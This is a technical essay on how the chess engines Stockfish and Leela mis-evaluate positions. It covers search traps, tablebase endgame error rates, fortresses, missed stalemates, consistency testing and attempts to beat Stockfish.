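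The search may also take a long time to find the refutation, especially if the refutation starts with an apparently bad move such as a queen sacrifice. Shawul's *Search traps in MCTS and chess* quotes a study which found that positions where a player can fall into a forced loss within a few moves are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. Minimax found these traps, but an older form of MCTS missed them and spent much of its time on much longer lines. This may be one reason MCTS succeeded in Go long before it did in chess.

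Traps can also make the average too high for the attacker. Shawul saw his averaging version score an attack on the king as a six-pawn lead, although the opponent had one move that ended the attack. Most of the opponent's replies lost, and they dominated the average.

Some participants in the discussion blamed random playouts and thought that AlphaZero, which has none, would avoid the problem. Shawul replied that his program had no playouts either and still fell into traps. A good policy (the probabilities the network gives to moves) should help more, because the search then tries likely refutations early. Shawul doubted that this would be enough, and in 2018 he complained that Leela still missed tactics only two plies deep. Such weaknesses evidently did not prevent Leela from beating Stockfish in the Chess.com final two years later.

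Muller also pointed out that any selective search, including alpha-beta with heavy reductions, can miss a good move that looks bad at first. Minimax has the advantage only after the search has found the refutation.

### Leela's endgame errors

In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque (2021) looked for both kinds of delay in endgames where tablebases give the correct result. Haque tested Leela on about 20.6 million four-piece positions and a sample of about 831,000 five-piece positions. The first row of the table shows the results for the policy alone, with no search.

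| Visits | Wrong moves, four pieces | Error rate, four pieces | Error rate, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47,581 | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 714 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 249 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 89 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The averaging search removed nearly all of the policy's errors, and every increase in visits removed more. In most positions where the search was wrong, the policy had been wrong too. But in a few, the policy's top move was correct and the search replaced it with a wrong one.

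One of these is a race between two pawns. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares, but only draws with a king move that the network scores slightly higher. In the winning line, both sides soon promote to a queen, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The network scores the positions along this line close to a draw until after the last check, 15 plies from the start, when it gives White more than 0.99.

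Leela's search began to reach the clearly winning positions after about 2,200 visits and chose the pawn move from about 2,700. Only the last 500 or so visits of this delay concern the backup rule. A minimax search with the same tree could have switched to the pawn move as soon as it had found an answer to each of Black's alternatives. The first 2,200 visits have a different cause, since neither averaging nor minimax can use a win that the search has not yet found.

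Leela took longer in an ending with a white pawn one step from promotion against a black rook. The network gave a drawing king move 0.91 and a winning one 0.85. The drawing move had the higher average for the first 6,000 visits, and Leela did not choose the winning move until about 12,000. The initial preference came from the evaluator, and a minimax search would also have started with the drawing move ahead. Much of the later delay probably came from keeping old scores in the average and from the rule of playing the most-visited move.

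Haque attributes the cases where search made things worse to errors that persist through a whole part of the tree. As visits accumulate, the policy has less influence and the network's position scores determine the choice. In an ending with king, queen and rook against king and queen, Leela first preferred a rook move that wins. After 36 visits, a king move that only draws had the higher average, and it stayed ahead through all 1,600 visits. More visits to the part of the tree after the king move added more scores that were too high. Minimax would have used the same scores, so changing the backup rule would probably not have corrected this mistake.

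## Where the evaluator still misleads the search

Stockfish's network makes lasting errors too, as Leela's does in endgames. Whether anything "exploits" them depends on which of three things the word means.

Stockfish can choose a bad move because the move leads to positions that the network overrates. Showing that this happened requires a better move that was available and evidence that the wrong scores caused the choice, such as the engine switching to the better move when someone corrects only those scores. A lost game is not enough evidence, because the position may already have been lost, or the search may have pruned the key reply for other reasons.

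An opponent can also steer the game into positions that Stockfish misjudges. The evidence for this would be an opponent that repeatedly does better against Stockfish, from different openings, than its general strength predicts. A single win proves little, even if it can be repeated. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues confirmed in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that Stockfish is deterministic when it runs on one thread to a fixed depth, so anyone who found one winning line against that set-up could replay it indefinitely.

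Finally, a score can be wrong without changing any move. If Stockfish shows +5 in a dead draw and every sensible move keeps the draw, the error misleads people who read the score but does not hurt the engine's result. These errors are the easiest to find because a tablebase or a contradiction between two scores is enough to reveal them.

### Fortresses

In a fortress, the evaluator can make the same error at nearly every leaf. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, gives a constructed example in which White has extra pieces but no way through, and Black only has to move the king back and forth. Stockfish scores White as clearly winning until the search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule.

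The fifty-move rule ends the game after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, and the search scores that position as exactly 0 without using the network. In January 2021 Stéphane Nicolet made the engine shrink its scores gradually as the count of such plies rises, to lower the risk of aimless shuffling in blocked positions (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210130-1220*, 2021).

To estimate how much this helps, suppose the network gives White +600 everywhere in a fortress, the engine takes off 1% for each ply on the count (a round figure), and the search follows every line to its full depth.

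| Depth in plies | White has no pawn moves or captures | White has one harmless pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +540 | +594 |
| 60 | +240 | +594 |
| 90 | +60 | +594 |
| 100 | 0 | +594 |
| 150 | 0 | +294 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, White delays the pawn move as long as possible because it resets the count. The search picks the lines where the shrinking has least effect, and a single spare pawn move hides the draw for another 100 plies. This harms White only if White passed up a real winning attempt earlier for the fortress.

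Issue 5023 on Stockfish's issue tracker concerns a real position with a similar problem. White has a rook, a bishop and three pawns against two rooks and four pawns, and the bishop pins one black rook to the king. Black seems to hold by moving the other rook back and forth. A user reports these results in *How deep can you analyse this FEN code?*:

| Version | Reported depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
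| Stockfish 16.1 | 7 | 67% chance of a White win, after a bishop move to b4 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 13 | 98% chance of a White win, after a bishop move to a3 |
| Stockfish 11 | 99 | 0.00 |

The first two results are for different moves, so they are not directly comparable, but the engine's confidence in its evaluation certainly did not fall. It then produced no results beyond depth 13. Stockfish 11, with its handcrafted evaluator, reached depth 99 and scored the position as a draw. The difference may lie in the search as much as in the evaluator, because the newer version stopped progressing long before it could search deep enough to reach a fifty-move draw.

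The developers fixed the sticking on 30 November 2025. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025), in 241,154 test games the new version won only 239 more than it lost. The fix lets the search continue but does not change the network's evaluation of the position.

A frozen score can still be correct. In *Interesting pawn ending and SF "bug"*, Uski shows Stockfish 14.1 giving +6.51 at reported depths of 67 and 68, after about a billion positions, with a main line that reached only 19 plies. If White was winning in that position, the frozen score did no harm.

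*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which a fortress kept Stockfish from a likely win against Leela. Stockfish had an attack and scored its position as a practically certain win. Leela then gave up its queen on move 47 to reach a position that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter. Stockfish manoeuvred for some 35 moves, sacrificed a rook to break in, and agreed to a draw after 132 moves.

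Leela profited from a position that Stockfish had misjudged. This was not a targeted attack, because Leela found the defence with its own evaluation and had no information about Stockfish's blind spots. It is unclear whether Stockfish's search exploited its own evaluator. That would require Stockfish to have passed up a better move earlier in the game, and McShane does not point to one. Stockfish later won the match.

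### The same weakness in two fast evaluators

When Stockfish used both a handcrafted evaluator and a neural network, the handcrafted evaluator misscored fortresses because it handled the lopsided positions where they occur. The developers made the engine call the network more often as moves passed without a capture or pawn move. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* records 5,836 wins and 5,653 losses in 51,824 fast games, and 1,747 wins and 1,590 losses in 29,768 slower ones, which are gains of about 1.2 and 1.8 Elo. Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* describes a later change that made the engine switch to the network sooner.

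The small second network later had the same weakness, as the fortress game from the May 2026 tests showed. The developers removed the network that month. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, this made the engine stronger in positions where it had underperformed, but the notes include no figure.

The LessWrong post assumes that Stockfish's many contributors have already worked against this weakness. A commenter disagreed, arguing that fortresses have not been a priority because detecting them gained too little strength on Fishtest to justify the extra code. The early repair is a counterexample, since it passed by winning more games. But the argument fits errors that rarely decide a game between two copies of Stockfish, such as missed stalemates.

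### Missed stalemates

A losing player can sometimes draw by giving away the last piece that can move, because capturing it results in stalemate. Until 2025, Stockfish's quiescence search did not check for stalemate because checking at every leaf took too much time. The engine could therefore use the network to evaluate a game that was already drawn and get a winning score.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025) gives a position in which Black can draw by capturing a pawn on c6 with a rook. Stockfish 16 found the move in less than a second, Stockfish 16.1 in about a minute and a half, and Stockfish 17.1 in three minutes, even though each version was stronger overall than the one before. The developer who wrote a fix thinks the time depends on how well each network judges positions in which few pieces can move.

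Pruning made the problem worse. Stockfish skips some checks when a quick count of the captures on the target square shows a loss of material, and a sacrifice that forces stalemate always fails that count. The repair of 18 April 2025 had three parts:

- The quiescence search checks for stalemate when the side to move has just lost its last rook or queen and has only its king and pawns left.

- The search keeps a check that sacrifices the last mobile rook or queen if the side to move would welcome a draw and the sacrifice does not open a square for its king.

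- The transposition table stores checkmates and stalemates with extra depth, so that a later quiescence search does not replace them with a network score.

In 401,556 slower games, the repaired version won 101,612 and lost 101,776, so the repair had no measurable effect on ordinary play. On 25 May the developers extended the second part to captures and to moves that do not give check. They also tested that change starting from a special collection of stalemate positions, where it gained 2.29 ± 1.3 Elo in fast games and 0.80 ± 0.8 in slower ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250525-1855* (2025).

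This blind spot could lead the search to exploit its own evaluator. A winning Stockfish with several good moves might choose the one that allowed stalemate, because the network scored the stalemated position as a win. The tests suggest that this was very rare, at least against another Stockfish with the same blind spot.

Other reported failures are harder to classify. According to a note from May 2026, Stockfish often plays trivial endgames badly at TCEC and fails to announce mate (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260524-1220* (2026)). If those endgames are easily won, the engine probably takes more moves than it needs but doesn't lose points. *Why is Stockfish with NNUE so blind sometimes* (ernst, 2022) collects positions that default Stockfish had failed to solve in a couple of hours each. In one of them, Stockfish with the handcrafted evaluator also preferred a wrong move after nearly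 two minutes and two billion positions. Users post such positions because the engine fails on them, so the positions can't show how common the failures are.

### Testing scores against each other

Metamorphic testing gives an error rate without needing the right score. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, it checks relations that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. For example, swapping White and Black should change the score's sign but not its size.

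Manuel Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 this way on more than 40,000 positions in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) and found violations of every relation they tried. When Martin and colleagues reproduced the colour-swap test, the two scores differed by more than a pawn, the loosest threshold used, in about 10% of positions. But the search went only to depth 10, and many of the positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate puzzles.

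Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela and Stockfish 15.1. They used four checks:

- The score should stay the same after a forced move, when a player has only one legal move.

- It should stay nearly the same after the move that the engine recommends.

- It should stay the same when the players swap sides.

- In positions without pawns or castling, it should stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected.

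The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the last used 200,000 random positions. Leela had 400 visits per position. Stockfish had 81,000 nodes with its network, or 4.1 million with its handcrafted evaluator, which made each version about as strong as Leela. Fluri and colleagues also ran the handcrafted version with 81,000 nodes. The table gives the share of positions in which the two scores differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

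| Check | Leela | Stockfish, network, 81,000 nodes | Stockfish, handcrafted, 81,000 nodes | Stockfish, handcrafted, 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Recommended move | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Swapped sides | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 0.09% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

In the Stockfish columns, searching fifty times as many nodes removed most of the large contradictions. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that more search improves consistency more than a better evaluator does. They did not repeat the test of the network version with more nodes. Leela's figures are not directly comparable with the rest, because Stockfish's scale reaches a certain win or loss much sooner, which inflates its differences. For Leela, the share of recommended moves that changed the score by more than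 0.5 fell from 3.2% with one visit to 0.07% with 100 and less than 0.01% with 3,200.

The contradictions in the swapped-sides test must come from the search, not the network. The network's inputs describe the board from each player's own side, so in Stockfish 15 and 15.1 a position and its colour-swapped twin have the same inputs and get the same network score.

Martin and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to the order in which the engine generates legal moves, which differs between the two versions of a position. Forcing the same order on both versions at depth 10 removed more than 95% of the differences in random positions and about 64% in positions from real games. At depth 20, it completely removed only about 10% and 5%, respectively, although roughly half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4.

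Deeper search did not help in the original collection of positions, where colour-swap violations rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points between depth 10 and the greater depths. In positions from real games, violations became much rarer. Of 21,000 such positions from the website Lichess, an average of 3.4% failed the left-right reflection test at depth 20, and almost none failed by more than 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results.

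A single score can be unstable, as in one position from a Magnus Carlsen game. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 scored it +0.66. The colour-swapped version should have scored −0.66, but Stockfish gave it −2.17. The two scores agreed reasonably well at depths 19, 21 and 23, and at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every one such mismatches stopped beyond some depth.

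Most of these results concern wrong scores and do not show whether Stockfish would have played a worse move. The tests also miss errors that all the related positions share, which are the most dangerous to a search. For example, if the network overrates a fortress by six pawns, it will overrate the colour-swapped fortress by the same amount, and the score will hardly change after a forced or recommended move.

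### Trying to beat it

People have little chance of testing Stockfish in normal games. Its developers say its lead over humans has become almost impossible to measure, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

Humans can win when Stockfish starts without some of its pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a discussion on LessWrong, a player rated around 2100 on Lichess reports beating Stockfish 16 on the first try when it started without a rook. We can learn little about the network's errors from this win, since the human began with a winning position. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, so it doesn't choose moves to confuse a weaker player. McShane reports that a version of Leela tuned for such games beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player, 14–2 in fast games despite starting without a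 knight.

Other engines are strong enough to punish Stockfish's mistakes, but they play every opponent in much the same way. Leela's queen sacrifice worked because Leela evaluated the fortress more accurately, and its wins in the TCEC finals owed much to the assigned openings. A fortress also usually secures only a draw. An opponent could win by steering Stockfish into positions it misjudges only if Stockfish overrated its own chances and turned down a safe draw, or missed an attack until it was too late.

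A program trained against a particular opponent could look for such positions systematically. Fluri and colleagues cite work on Go in which simple strategies designed this way beat strong programs. In their own chess experiments, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. With 1,600 visits per position, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% in a random search. But they ran it only against Leela, and it looked for inconsistent scores, not for ways to win games.

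No widely known method beats current Stockfish repeatedly from an even position. A determined but unsuccessful attempt to find one would be stronger evidence that none exists, but most of the testing so far had other aims. Fishtest compares versions with nearly the same blind spots, and the consistency tests don't involve playing games. A stronger test would freeze one version of Stockfish, train an opponent against it over millions of games from varied openings, then check whether the opponent still won when Stockfish had more time and several threads.
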